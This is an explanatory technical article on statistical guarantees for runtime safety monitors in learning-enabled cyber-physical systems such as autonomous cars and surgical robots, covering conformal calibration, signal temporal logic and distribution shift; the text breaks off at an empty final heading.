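# Runtime safety monitors for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems: statistical guarantees under distribution shift

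## What a runtime safety monitor is and what can be guaranteed about it

A runtime safety monitor is a program that observes a machine while it operates and raises an alarm when the machine breaks a safety rule or is about to break one. Engineers attach such monitors to learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled physical machines with at least one trained component, such as a neural network that recognises obstacles or steers. Driverless cars, drones and surgical robots can all be such systems. Engineers do not specify how the trained component should react to each sensor reading, and its behaviour can change sharply when the readings stop resembling its training data. Researchers have therefore tried to back the monitor's alarms with statistical guarantees, for instance that at most 5% of fault-free runs set off an alarm. Most of these guarantees assume that the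 data in operation are of the same kind as the data used in calibration, when engineers set the alarm threshold on recorded runs. If that assumption fails, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on the monitor's design.

### A racing car and the gap that verification leaves

A small autonomous racing car has served as a test case since Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer it through hallways. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, simulate the car on a square course of four corridors, each 20 m long and 1.5 m wide. Its only sensor is a LIDAR, a laser range finder that measures the distance to the nearest wall along 21 rays, up to 5 m. A network with two layers of 64 neurons turns these distances into a steering angle. The throttle is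 constant, so the controller cannot brake. The car's state consists of its two position coordinates, speed and heading. To be safe, the car must stay more than 0.3 m from every wall, which leaves it a band 0.9 m wide in the middle of the corridor.

Before deploying such a car, engineers can test it or verify it. Verification means using a mathematical model of the car, sensor and corridor to compute every state the car could reach from a given set of starting points, then checking that none of those states breaks the rule. Ivanov and colleagues tried this for seven seconds of driving from a starting strip 20 cm wide. Their tool could handle about 40 LIDAR rays, while a full scan has 1,081. Each ray may hit one wall or another, so the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of rays.

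They then drove twelve controllers, all with 21 rays, down a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one, ten runs each. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs ended without a crash, compared with only 76 when the surfaces were left uncovered. Two controllers that had passed verification completed zero and two safe runs out of ten, while one that the tool had failed to verify completed eight. A ray that bounces off a shiny surface returns a reading as if there were no obstacle in that direction. The proofs were correct for the model, but these reflections made the real hallway differ from it.

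Testing has a different weakness, since engineers can only test situations they have thought of or happened to meet. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add that trained components often have no written specification to test against, and that their intended environments are open and changing. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still report severe difficulties of scale and specification in applying formal verification directly to large neural networks. They also point out that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly. A monitor has an easier job than a verifier in one respect, because it needs to assess only the machine's current situation.

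### The monitor's loop

At every time step, the monitor observes the state of the system, computes a score for how close the system is to danger, compares the score with a threshold, and stays silent or raises an alarm. If it raises an alarm, something other than the monitor has to act.

In the version by Lin and colleagues, the monitor takes the car's last five states, and a second neural network predicts the next five. The monitor computes a predicted safety margin by subtracting the required 0.3 m from the smallest distance between the predicted path and any wall. Because the prediction may be wrong, the margin must exceed a threshold C that allows for prediction error. Suppose C is 0.10 m. If the predicted path comes within 0.45 m of a wall, the margin is 0.15 m and the alarm stays off. If the path comes within 0.38 m, the margin is 0.08 m and the alarm goes off, although the car would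 still meet the 0.3 m requirement if the prediction were exact. (Other monitors use a score that rises with danger and raise the alarm when it exceeds the threshold.) Lin and colleagues set C by a form of conformal prediction, a method that uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. Its standard form requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering past and future observations would not change their joint probability.

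Systems usually respond to an alarm using the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee that normally runs the machine, a simple and trustworthy controller that stands ready, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. Control can also return to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). The handover takes time. At the ten sensor readings per second that Ivanov and colleagues used, five steps last half a second, in which a car at their top speed of about 2.4 m/s covers 1.2 m. An alarm one step before a collision may be formally correct but too late for the fallback controller to prevent it.

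Lin and colleagues also assume that their monitor knows the car's position and the map without error, so a faulty LIDAR affects the steering network but not the monitor. On public roads, the driving software and its monitor often rely on the same cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, which relies on cameras alone and includes a function meant to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade their view. Investigators identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they reviewed, the software either missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. By Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering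 analysis.

### Distribution shift and where it comes from

Glare and reflections are examples of distribution shift, in which the data a system meets in operation follow a different probability distribution from the data used to train or calibrate it. An input from outside the training distribution is called out-of-distribution. When engineers fix a monitor's threshold before deployment, the calibration data matter as much as the training data, because the threshold depends only on the size of the prediction errors in the calibration runs. The monitor by Lin and colleagues instead updates C while the car drives, using the prediction errors observed so far.

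Changed surroundings are the most familiar cause of distribution shift. In a second experiment by Lin and colleagues, a car that had learned to race with one other vehicle on the track met up to five. Sensors can also fail while the surroundings stay the same. For the corridor car, the researchers deleted three or five of the 21 rays in some runs and added random noise to the readings in others. A third cause is a change in the machine's own dynamics, for example from a worn tyre or a heavier load. The gap between simulator and reality can cause a shift even if nothing changes after deployment, because the simulator left something out, as Ivanov and colleagues found with the shiny surfaces in their hallway. These causes can overlap, since those surfaces also made the sensor fail.

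Distribution shift does not always make a system unsafe. Lin and colleagues show this with a small neural network controlling a cart that must balance a pole. They varied gravity and the length and mass of the pole, then measured how unusual the resulting motions were compared with the training runs. In many settings the motions became very improbable but the pole stayed up. Changes in mass did little harm on average, whereas higher gravity tended to cause failures. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unusual input would therefore raise many needless alarms. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) note that over-cautious patient monitors in hospitals cause alarm fatigue, which puts patients at risk. They argue for monitoring the safety rule directly, with a method that is itself robust to shift.

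### Three different guarantees

The phrase "with probability 95%" means quite different things in different papers on monitors, depending on what the probability bounds and what it ranges over.

Coverage is a statement about predictions. Write ρ for the true safety margin over the next few steps and ρ̂ for the predicted one. The guarantee is

$$P(\rho \ge \hat\rho - C) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where δ is the allowed error rate. In standard conformal prediction this probability ranges over the random draw of the calibration data together with one fresh case from the same source. In the adaptive version that Lin and colleagues use, the figure is an average over the time steps of a long deployment, and it promises nothing about any particular step. Either way, coverage counts easy and dangerous moments alike. Take 1,000 time steps and δ = 0.1, and suppose that a violation is coming at 20 of the steps.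 If the monitor stays silent at such a step, the true margin has fallen below the bound, so misses can occur only among the 100 or so steps where coverage is allowed to fail. But all 20 could be among those 100. Coverage of 90% is compatible with a monitor that misses every violation.

A bound on false alarms is a statement about what happens when nothing is wrong:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no violation}) \le \alpha.$$

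It matters a great deal whether a false-alarm probability applies to each time step or to a whole run. At ten readings a second, a 5% probability per time step would mean one false alarm every two seconds on average. Many robot monitors are calibrated per run instead. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) records the highest danger score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest of these as the threshold. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those 19, it has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the highest score and setting off a false alarm, so α = 0.05. This probability is for a single new run. By the same ranking argument, the chance that at least one of the next 100 successful runs sets off an alarm is 100/119, or about 84%.

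A guarantee for a whole deployment requires a different construction. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safety proof made at design time. The proof relies on a function of the system's state whose expected value must not rise faster than the proof allows. The monitor tests from a single stream of observations whether the function still meets this condition, and it keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α, however long the machine runs. The guarantee covers only false alarms. The paper reports experiments on how quickly the monitor detects a real violation but gives no bound on the delay.

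A bound on missed violations conditions on the opposite event:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{violation}) \ge 1 - \beta,$$

with β as the permitted miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove such a bound for driver warnings and robotic grasping. They note that a system which always warns satisfies it trivially, so the bound is worth having only together with a low false-alarm rate. It also needs recorded examples of danger. For a miss rate of 5%, their algorithm always warns if it has 19 unsafe examples or fewer, and in practice they find that about 30 suffice for a useful system. That is a modest number for near misses in traffic and an unpleasant one for crashes of an expensive robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) says openly that its failure monitor has no formal guarantee of detecting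 failures, because calibrating for one would take data from failed runs as well as successful ones.

Luo and colleagues also note that their probability applies to each dangerous event individually, and that misses may be correlated. A driver who will meet one such event in a lifetime can rely on the figure, but a company with a large fleet must allow for many cars missing the same kind of event at once. The chance of an accident without warning depends on both the miss rate and how often runs turn unsafe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) multiplies the two, so if one run in five becomes unsafe and the monitor misses at most 10% of those, at most 2% of all runs become unsafe without warning.

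All three guarantees are also averages over situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) warn in *CUBICS* that a single failure probability can hide a component's weakness in particular conditions, such as heavy rain. If 5% of dangerous events happen in heavy rain, a monitor could miss 40% of those and 3% of the rest and still have an overall miss rate below 5%.

### Precision, recall and timeliness

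Apart from guarantees, researchers compare monitors by counting correct and incorrect alarms. In an invented example, a car drives for 1,000 time steps and hits a wall four times. An alarm is correct if a collision follows within the next five steps, so the monitor should raise an alarm at 20 steps.

| | Collision within five steps | No collision within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 12 |
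| Silence | 2 | 968 |

Recall is the share of dangerous steps at which the monitor raised an alarm, 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, 18 of 30, or 60%. The false-alarm rate, which α bounds, is the share of safe steps at which the monitor raised an alarm, 12 of 980, or 1.2%. When danger is rare, precision can be mediocre even if the false-alarm rate is low. If collisions were ten times rarer and the monitor's two error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 13%.

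Timeliness is the number of steps by which the alarm precedes the violation. Suppose the alarms before the four collisions began five, five, four and four steps ahead and continued until impact, which accounts for the 18 correct alarms in the table. The average timeliness is then 4.5 steps, out of a possible five for a monitor that looks five steps ahead. This average can mislead on its own, because a monitor that warned of only one of the four collisions, but five steps early, would have an average timeliness of five steps and a recall of 25%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same point about average detection time, which a detector can keep low by raising alarms on very few runs or instantly on all of them.

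Studies also differ in how they measure a monitor's performance. Lin and colleagues measure how far an alarm precedes a violation. The surgical-robot study scores whole runs and counts a failure as detected when the alarm comes at or after the moment the failure begins. A monitor with 90% recall by that measure may still raise its alarms too late for the fallback controller to prevent the failures.

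## Predicting violations of a safety rule and calibrating the prediction

The corridor car's monitor compares a threshold with a predicted margin, which is a distance to a wall. Many safety rules are harder to reduce to a distance. For example, a rule may require a car that drifts from the middle of its lane to return within five seconds. To monitor such rules, engineers need a general method for turning a rule and a trajectory into a number.

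### Turning a rule into a number

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Its smallest statements are inequalities about the state at one moment, written $h(x_t) \ge 0$, where $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$. For "at least 0.3 m from every wall", $h(x_t)$ is the distance to the nearest wall minus 0.3. Larger rules combine smaller ones, and each has a robustness value $\rho$ that follows from the values of its parts:

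| Rule | When it holds at time $t$ | Robustness value $\rho$ at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h(x) \ge 0$ | the inequality holds now | $h(x_t)$ |
| not φ | φ fails | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
| always$_{[a,b]}$ φ | φ holds at every step from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the smallest value of φ over those steps |
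| eventually$_{[a,b]}$ φ | φ holds at some step from $t+a$ to $t+b$ | the largest value of φ over those steps |
| φ until$_{[a,b]}$ ψ | ψ holds at some step $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$, and φ holds up to then | for each $t'$, the smaller of ψ's value at $t'$ and φ's lowest value up to $t'$; then the largest of these |

Suppose a forecast puts the corridor car 0.62, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.47 m from the nearest wall over the next five steps. The rule is always$_{[1,5]}$ (distance ≥ 0.3 m). Subtracting the limit gives 0.32, 0.25, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.17 m. The rule must hold at every step, so its robustness value is the smallest of these, 0.14 m. Suppose the car must also be at least 0.6 m from both walls at some point in the five steps. Subtracting 0.6 m gives 0.02, −0.05, −0.11, −0.16 and −0.13 m. This "eventually" requirement has to hold at only one step, so its robustness value is the largest of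 these, 0.02 m. Joining the two requirements with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, 0.02 m.

A positive value means the trajectory satisfies the rule, and a negative value means it breaks the rule. The size of the value measures the margin, so at 0.14 m, every distance could shrink by almost 14 cm without a violation. The margin is harder to interpret if one part of a rule is in metres and another in metres per second, because the minimum then compares unlike quantities. Engineers have to choose a scale for each part, and that choice affects which part determines the result.

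### Forecasting the rest of the run

The monitor has observed the trajectory only up to the present. Without a forecast, it can determine whether the rule will be satisfied only if every possible continuation satisfies the rule or every one breaks it. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses a trajectory predictor to forecast the next $H$ states from the observed states. The forecast must reach the last step that the rule refers to, so the method covers only rules with finite time windows. The monitor then computes the predicted robustness value $\hat\rho$ from the observed and forecast states together.

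The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the states one at a time and carries a memory forward. The probability guarantee would hold for any other predictor, but a bad one would increase the threshold and make the monitor raise more alarms.

### Setting the threshold from past errors

Engineers set the threshold with split conformal prediction. They split recorded runs into two groups, train the predictor on one, and hold out the other, with $K$ runs, for calibration. The calibration runs must be new to the predictor, because its errors on training runs would probably be smaller than its errors in operation.

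Each held-out run has a nonconformity score, $R = \hat\rho - \rho$, where $\hat\rho$ is the robustness value predicted at the chosen moment and $\rho$ is the true value, computed from what happened afterwards. If the car was predicted to stay at least 0.52 m from the wall and it came within 0.41 m, the score is 0.11 m. The score is positive when the forecast was too optimistic and negative when it was too pessimistic.

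The engineers then choose an allowed error rate δ, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and set

$$C = R_{(p)}, \qquad p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where $R_{(p)}$ is the $p$-th smallest score and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. During operation, the monitor stays silent only if $\hat\rho > C$.

Suppose 19 calibration runs have these scores in metres: −0.09, −0.07, −0.06, −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.16. With δ = 0.1, $p$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so $C$ is the 18th smallest score, 0.11 m. The car's predicted robustness value of 0.14 m exceeds $C$, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the lower bound on the true value is 0.03 m. With δ = 0.05, $p$ is 19 and $C$ is 0.16 m, so the same prediction would raise an alarm.

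### Why the threshold works

The proof considers the rank of the new run's score. Let $R_0$ be that score, which becomes known only when the outcome does. Line up all $K+1$ scores, old and new, from smallest to largest, and assume that no two are equal. If the runs are exchangeable, reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places. If it takes one of the first $p$ places, at most $p-1$ old scores lie below it, and it cannot exceed the $p$-th smallest old score, which is $C$. If it takes a later place, at least $p$ old scores lie below it, and it does exceed $C$. Therefore

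$$P(R_0 \le C) = \frac{p}{K+1} \ge 1-\delta.$$

In the example this is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Ties can only raise the probability. Since $\rho = \hat\rho - R_0$, the true robustness is at least $\hat\rho - C$ whenever $R_0 \le C$. If the monitor also raises no alarm, $\hat\rho - C$ is positive, so the car follows the rule.

The argument uses exchangeability only to show that the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the scores. Independent runs from the same source are exchangeable, but independence is not required. If forecasts are systematically worse in operation than in calibration, the new score is more likely to rank near the top, and the 90% guarantee no longer follows.

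Lindemann and colleagues write that if $\hat\rho > C$, the rule holds with probability at least 1 − δ. This is easy to misread because, as they note, their probabilities are unconditional. The proof limits how often the monitor raises no alarm *and* the car breaks the rule, which is at most 10% of all runs in the example. It does not limit the share of violations among runs without an alarm. If the monitor raised no alarm in only half of all runs, up to 20% of those could end in a violation.

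The probability is also taken over the random draw of the calibration set. Engineers draw one calibration set and keep it, so the real coverage of their threshold may be above or below average. With 19 runs and δ = 0.1, about one calibration set in twelve gives a threshold whose real coverage is below 80%. This uncertainty shrinks as the calibration set grows. Lindemann and colleagues used 5,680 runs and a 95% target in one experiment. With a set of that size, real coverage typically differs from the target by about 0.3 percentage points.

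### One score per run

The 100 forecasts in a run of 100 steps are not 100 separate calibration cases, because a car that is hard to predict at one step is usually hard to predict at the next. In the extreme case, the error is constant throughout each run, and the 19 calibration runs yield 1,900 scores but only 19 different values. An engineer who treated the scores as separate cases could ask for δ = 0.001 and would get $p$ = 1,900, which selects the largest score, 0.16 m. But a new run's error exceeds all 19 old ones with probability 1/20, so the real error rate would be 5%, fifty times the stated one.

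In their driving experiments, Luo and colleagues pick one vehicle trajectory at random from each recorded scene because trajectories within a scene are correlated. They consider separate scenes distinct enough to treat as exchangeable.

The guarantee's coverage depends on what the single score measures. Lindemann and colleagues fix the moment of the forecast in advance, so their guarantee applies to one forecast per run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares two other scores, the error at a randomly chosen step of each run and the largest error anywhere in the run. Using the largest error gives a bound that holds at all steps of a new run at once, but the bound is looser. For a rule about the space in front of a simulated robot over the current and last 16 steps, the allowance for error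 rose from 0.56 to 5.61. The share of steps that the monitor could certify as safe fell from 87% to 37%, although the robot kept the rule at practically every step.

With one score per run, strict error targets require many runs. The position $p$ must not exceed $K$, so $(K+1)(1-\delta) \le K$, which means $K \ge (1-\delta)/\delta$. An error rate of 0.1 takes at least 9 runs, 0.05 takes 19, 0.01 takes 99 and 0.001 takes 999. With fewer runs the threshold is infinite, as Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, which extends the method to data that have shifted by a limited amount. The alarm is then always on. With exactly the minimum number of runs, the threshold equals the largest score, so a single unusually bad forecast determines it.

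### Calibrating the rule or each predicted state

Lindemann and colleagues call the monitor described so far the direct method, because it calibrates the error in the rule's robustness value. Their indirect method first calibrates the error in each forecast state. The score at each future step is the distance between the forecast state and the true state, and calibration produces a radius around each forecast. All $H$ true states must fall within their radii with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that at least one falls outside is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the method allows each step an error rate of only δ/$H$.

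The monitor then computes the worst robustness value that any trajectory within the radii could have. This is easy for the corridor car, since a position error of 10 cm changes the distance to a wall by at most 10 cm. Suppose that the radii for the five steps are 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.18 m. The forecast distances of 0.62, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.47 m then shrink to worst cases of 0.59, 0.49, 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29 m. The last is below the 0.3 m limit, so the indirect monitor raises an alarm, which the direct one did not. It also locates the problem at the fifth step, even though the fourth has the smallest forecast distance, so a planner could change only the end of the path. For rules with several parts, the monitor can also identify the part at risk. Before computing worst cases, it has to rewrite the rule without "not", because negation reverses the sign of the robustness value and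 would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

This detail requires more calibration data. With five steps and δ = 0.1, each step is allotted 0.02, which requires at least 49 calibration runs, more than the 19 in the example. For 200 steps at δ = 0.05, the minimum is 3,999. The indirect method is also more conservative, because it allows for errors at every step, including errors that would not change the rule's value.

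Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds, or 200 steps. They trained the predictor on 1,520 runs, calibrated on 5,680 and tested on 100, with δ = 0.05. Neither monitor failed to warn of a violation in any test run, and the indirect method gave visibly lower robustness estimates. They also tested two neural lane-keeping controllers on a long 180-degree left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. They used only the direct method there because simulation was slow and they had only 200 calibration runs per controller. One rule limited how far the car could stray from the lane centre after the first ten seconds. The other required any larger drift to end within five seconds and the car to stay near the centre for another five. They used the same predictor for both rules without retraining it.

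| Direct method, 100 test runs each | Runs where the bound held (target 95) | Silent runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, minimum altitude | 96 | 0 |
| Car trained by imitation, stay in lane | 95 | 1 |
| Car with learned safety constraint, stay in lane | 95 | 0 |
| Car trained by imitation, recover from drift | 98 | 1 |
| Car with learned safety constraint, recover from drift | 92 | 2 |

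The 92 is within the range that chance can produce with 100 test runs and 200 calibration runs. All the runs came from the same simulator under the same conditions, so these tests confirm the mathematics in the setting where it should apply.

### Intervals that fit the situation

The direct method uses the same threshold on a straight stretch as just before a corner, although forecasts are usually worse before a corner. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, let the allowance for prediction error vary with the state. They skip the trajectory forecast and train a neural network to predict two quantiles of the robustness value from the current state. With a total error rate of 10%, these are the value that 5% of possible futures fall below and the value that 5% exceed.

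The network learns quantiles from an asymmetric penalty called the pinball loss. When it learns the 5% quantile, an estimate that is too high by some amount costs 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The estimate that minimises the average cost is the one that 5% of outcomes fall below. Because the network can be wrong, a conformal step follows. The nonconformity score for a calibration run is

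$$R = \max(\hat q_{\text{low}} - \rho,\ \rho - \hat q_{\text{high}}),$$

which is positive if the true value lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies inside. The engineers take the same $p$-th smallest score as before and move both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. If the score is negative, the intervals shrink, which corrects a network that has been too cautious.

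If the interval is entirely above zero, the monitor predicts that the machine will keep the rule. If it is entirely below zero, the monitor predicts a violation, and if it includes zero, the outcome is uncertain. For example, the corridor car's interval might be 0.03 to 0.32 m on a straight stretch and −0.06 to 0.28 m at a corner, where a cautious monitor would raise an alarm.

The network is specific to one rule, which helps its accuracy, but a new rule requires a new network. Cairoli and her co-authors show how to combine existing monitors for rules joined by "and" or "or" without retraining. Lindemann and colleagues' predictor works for any rule about the states it forecasts, though in the direct method each rule still needs its own threshold.

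The interval widths vary from state to state, but the guarantee holds only on average over states, so the network may produce intervals that are too narrow at one corner and too wide everywhere else. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, give more weight to calibration runs that started near the current state, so the guarantee holds approximately in a neighbourhood of that state. They also apply the method to time robustness, which measures how far one can shift a trajectory in time before the verdict on the rule changes. This helps because a distance margin does not measure how long the fallback controller has to act.

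### Several possible futures

A car approaching a junction may go straight, turn left or turn right. If right turns are forbidden, two of these futures satisfy the rule by a wide margin and the third violates it by a wide margin. A single interval must cover nearly all outcomes, so it runs from a large negative value to a large positive one and does not show which choice is safe.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, therefore compute a separate interval for each kind of future, or mode. They train a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to produce many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts these by mode, and the monitor takes the quantiles of the robustness values within each mode. The conformal step uses only calibration runs of the same mode,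 so the rank argument applies to each mode separately. The target was 90% coverage in every mode.

| Scenario and rule | Width of a single interval | Total width of separate intervals | Coverage by mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three stable levels, reach the highest | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Crossroad, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
| Crossroad, keep distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
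| Crossroad with a pedestrian, all rules together | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Navigation around obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

Separate intervals for each mode roughly halved the width where the modes had clearly different robustness values. In the crossroad with the other car, where all modes were safe, they made the total width 18% larger. Cairoli and her co-authors report that coverage always met the target, but it was two to four percentage points short in three of the sixteen modes.

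The width in the last row is infinite because the agent seldom took two of its four routes. Each mode needs its own calibration runs, and a mode with too few gets an infinite threshold, as a single rule does. This is a serious limitation for safety because dangerous manoeuvres are often rare. An imperfect classifier can also undermine the guarantee. If engineers use it to sort the calibration runs but judge coverage by the true modes, the calibration runs and the runs used to judge coverage are no longer exchangeable. In these experiments, a trained classifier gave almost the same widths as the exact one.

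### Camera images and rules that change

The monitors described so far receive the machine's state directly, and most of them need at least a new calibration when the rule changes. The indirect method is an exception because its radii do not depend on the rule, so they can be reused for a new rule that looks no further ahead. Hoxha and colleagues address both problems. Their monitor takes only images as input and checks rules about the recent past, such as "the space ahead has been clear for the last four steps", so it does not need to forecast, but it has to infer distances and speeds from pixels.

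The engineers first fix a dictionary of simple statements. In the experiments, it contains seven safety quantities, each with "always" and "eventually" over five time windows, which makes 70 statements. A network estimates the robustness values of all 70 from the images, and the monitor computes the value of any rule that combines them with "and" and "or" by taking minima and maxima. Minima and maxima do not magnify errors, so if none of the 70 estimates is more than 0.5 too high, no such rule's estimate is either. Calibration therefore needs only one score per run, the largest overestimate among the 70 after scaling. The resulting threshold is valid for all such rules at once, without dividing δ among them. For a tighter bound on one rule, the monitor can recompute the threshold from stored errors of the statements that the rule uses, without new data.

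Hoxha and colleagues compared the dictionary monitor with a "rolling" monitor that estimates only the seven current quantities and keeps past estimates in memory. This is easier for the network, but the rolling monitor has to allow for the largest error at any remembered step, so its allowance grows with the time window. They calibrated for 90% coverage at a randomly chosen step. On simulated crossroads with a robot and pedestrians, the rolling monitor's allowance for one rule rose from 0.21 with a one-step window to 2.25 with a 16-step window, while the dictionary monitor's rose from 0.33 to 0.56. A baseline that divides δ among all the separate estimates reached 6.68. On driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, rendered as overhead images, the dictionary monitor had the smaller allowance for this rule at every window length.

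Coverage exceeded 90% for every rule, but in the Waymo results the dictionary monitor still missed many violations of one safety-critical rule. The car followed that rule at 96% of the time steps, and the monitor certified 85% of all steps as safe, including 32% of the steps at which the car was breaking the rule. Because violations were so rare, missing about a third of them used up little of the 10% error allowance.

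### Calibrating on unsafe examples

To bound missed violations, engineers can apply the rank argument to unsafe runs only. Luo and colleagues start from the predicted safety margin, as the other monitors do, but calibrate it differently. They discard all recorded cases that ended safely and keep the predicted margins of the $M$ cases that ended in danger. For a new case, the monitor counts how many of these $M$ margins are lower than the new one, and calls this number $N$. It raises an alarm if

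$$\frac{N+1}{M+1} \le 1-\varepsilon,$$

where ε is a setting that the engineers choose, and it breaks ties at random. In words, the monitor stays silent only if the new case looks safer than almost every recorded case that turned out badly.

If a new case that will become unsafe is exchangeable with the recorded unsafe cases, its margin is equally likely to have any of the $M+1$ possible ranks among theirs. Luo and colleagues use this to prove that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$. For a miss rate of 5% and 30 unsafe examples, they would set ε to 0.05 − 1/31, or about 0.018, and the monitor would raise no alarm only if the new margin exceeded all 30 recorded margins. An unsafe case does so with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. If the largest predicted margin among the corridor car's unsafe runs were 0.12 m, the forecast of 0.14 m would again cause no alarm. This threshold has a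 different meaning from the earlier one of 0.11 m, which came from forecasting errors in runs of every kind.

Thirty examples is few by ordinary statistical standards. Hoeffding's inequality, the general bound that Luo and colleagues use for comparison, requires about 600 examples to show with 95% confidence that a fixed monitor misses fewer than 5% of dangerous cases, even if the monitor misses none. An exact binomial calculation requires 59, also with no misses. These larger samples give a stronger guarantee, which applies to the particular monitor in use, while the conformal bound is an average over possible calibration sets.

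Luo and colleagues prove that if a monitor uses only the order of the predicted margins and guarantees a miss rate of at most β for every possible distribution, it must raise false alarms in at least a fraction $1-(M+1)\beta$ of safe cases, where $M$ is the number of unsafe examples. With nine unsafe examples and β = 0.05, that is at least half of safe cases.

On the nuScenes dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore, they calibrated on 50 to 70 unsafe examples. Miss rates stayed within the proven bound, and false alarms were well below 1%. They also tested the monitor on a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. With ε = 0.05, the monitor missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With ε = 0.1, the figures were 10% and 4%. When they replaced the network's prediction with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within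 its bound, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of successful grasps. The bound on misses therefore holds for any predictor, but the monitor needs a good predictor to keep false alarms low.

Interval monitors can also have a bound on missed violations. In the 2025 journal paper on conditional validity, Cairoli and colleagues calibrate separately on runs that kept the rule and runs that broke it, so 1 − δ coverage holds within each group. A run that will break the rule has a negative true robustness value, so any interval that covers this value has a negative lower end. A monitor that raises an alarm unless the whole interval is above zero therefore misses at most a fraction δ of violations.

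Calibrating on unsafe cases alone also keeps the bound valid when danger is more or less frequent in operation than in the recordings, because the safe cases play no part in it. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from the calibration data, which had little effect on the results. Engineers can therefore collect near misses deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. The dangerous cases in operation must still be of the same kind as the recorded ones. For example, a driver-warning system calibrated on cars that brake suddenly has no guarantee for a cyclist who swerves into the lane.

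## Alarm thresholds calibrated on normal operation

A monitor that forecasts a robustness value needs a written rule, the machine's state and a model of how that state will change. A second common design needs none of these. Engineers choose a score for how unusual the current input or behaviour is, record the score during normal operation, and set the threshold so that few normal cases exceed it. The surgical-robot monitor that took its threshold from 19 successful runs uses this design.

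The rank argument carries over, with the unusualness score in place of the prediction error. Let $s_1, \dots, s_K$ be the scores of $K$ normal cases and $s$ the score of the new case. The monitor computes the p-value, which is the share of cases, counting the new one, that score at least as high as the new one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$. If the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, this happens with probability at most α. For example, if two of 99 recorded scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 3/100, so the monitor raises an alarm at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01.

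This calibration does not bound the rate of missed violations, because the recorded cases are all normal and give no information about how the monitor scores dangerous ones. Even a monitor that drew its scores at random would satisfy the false-alarm bound. With α = 0.05, it would raise an alarm in 5% of normal cases and miss 95% of dangerous ones. Only experiments can show whether a real score does better, and only for the dangers that engineers included.

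### Scoring camera images

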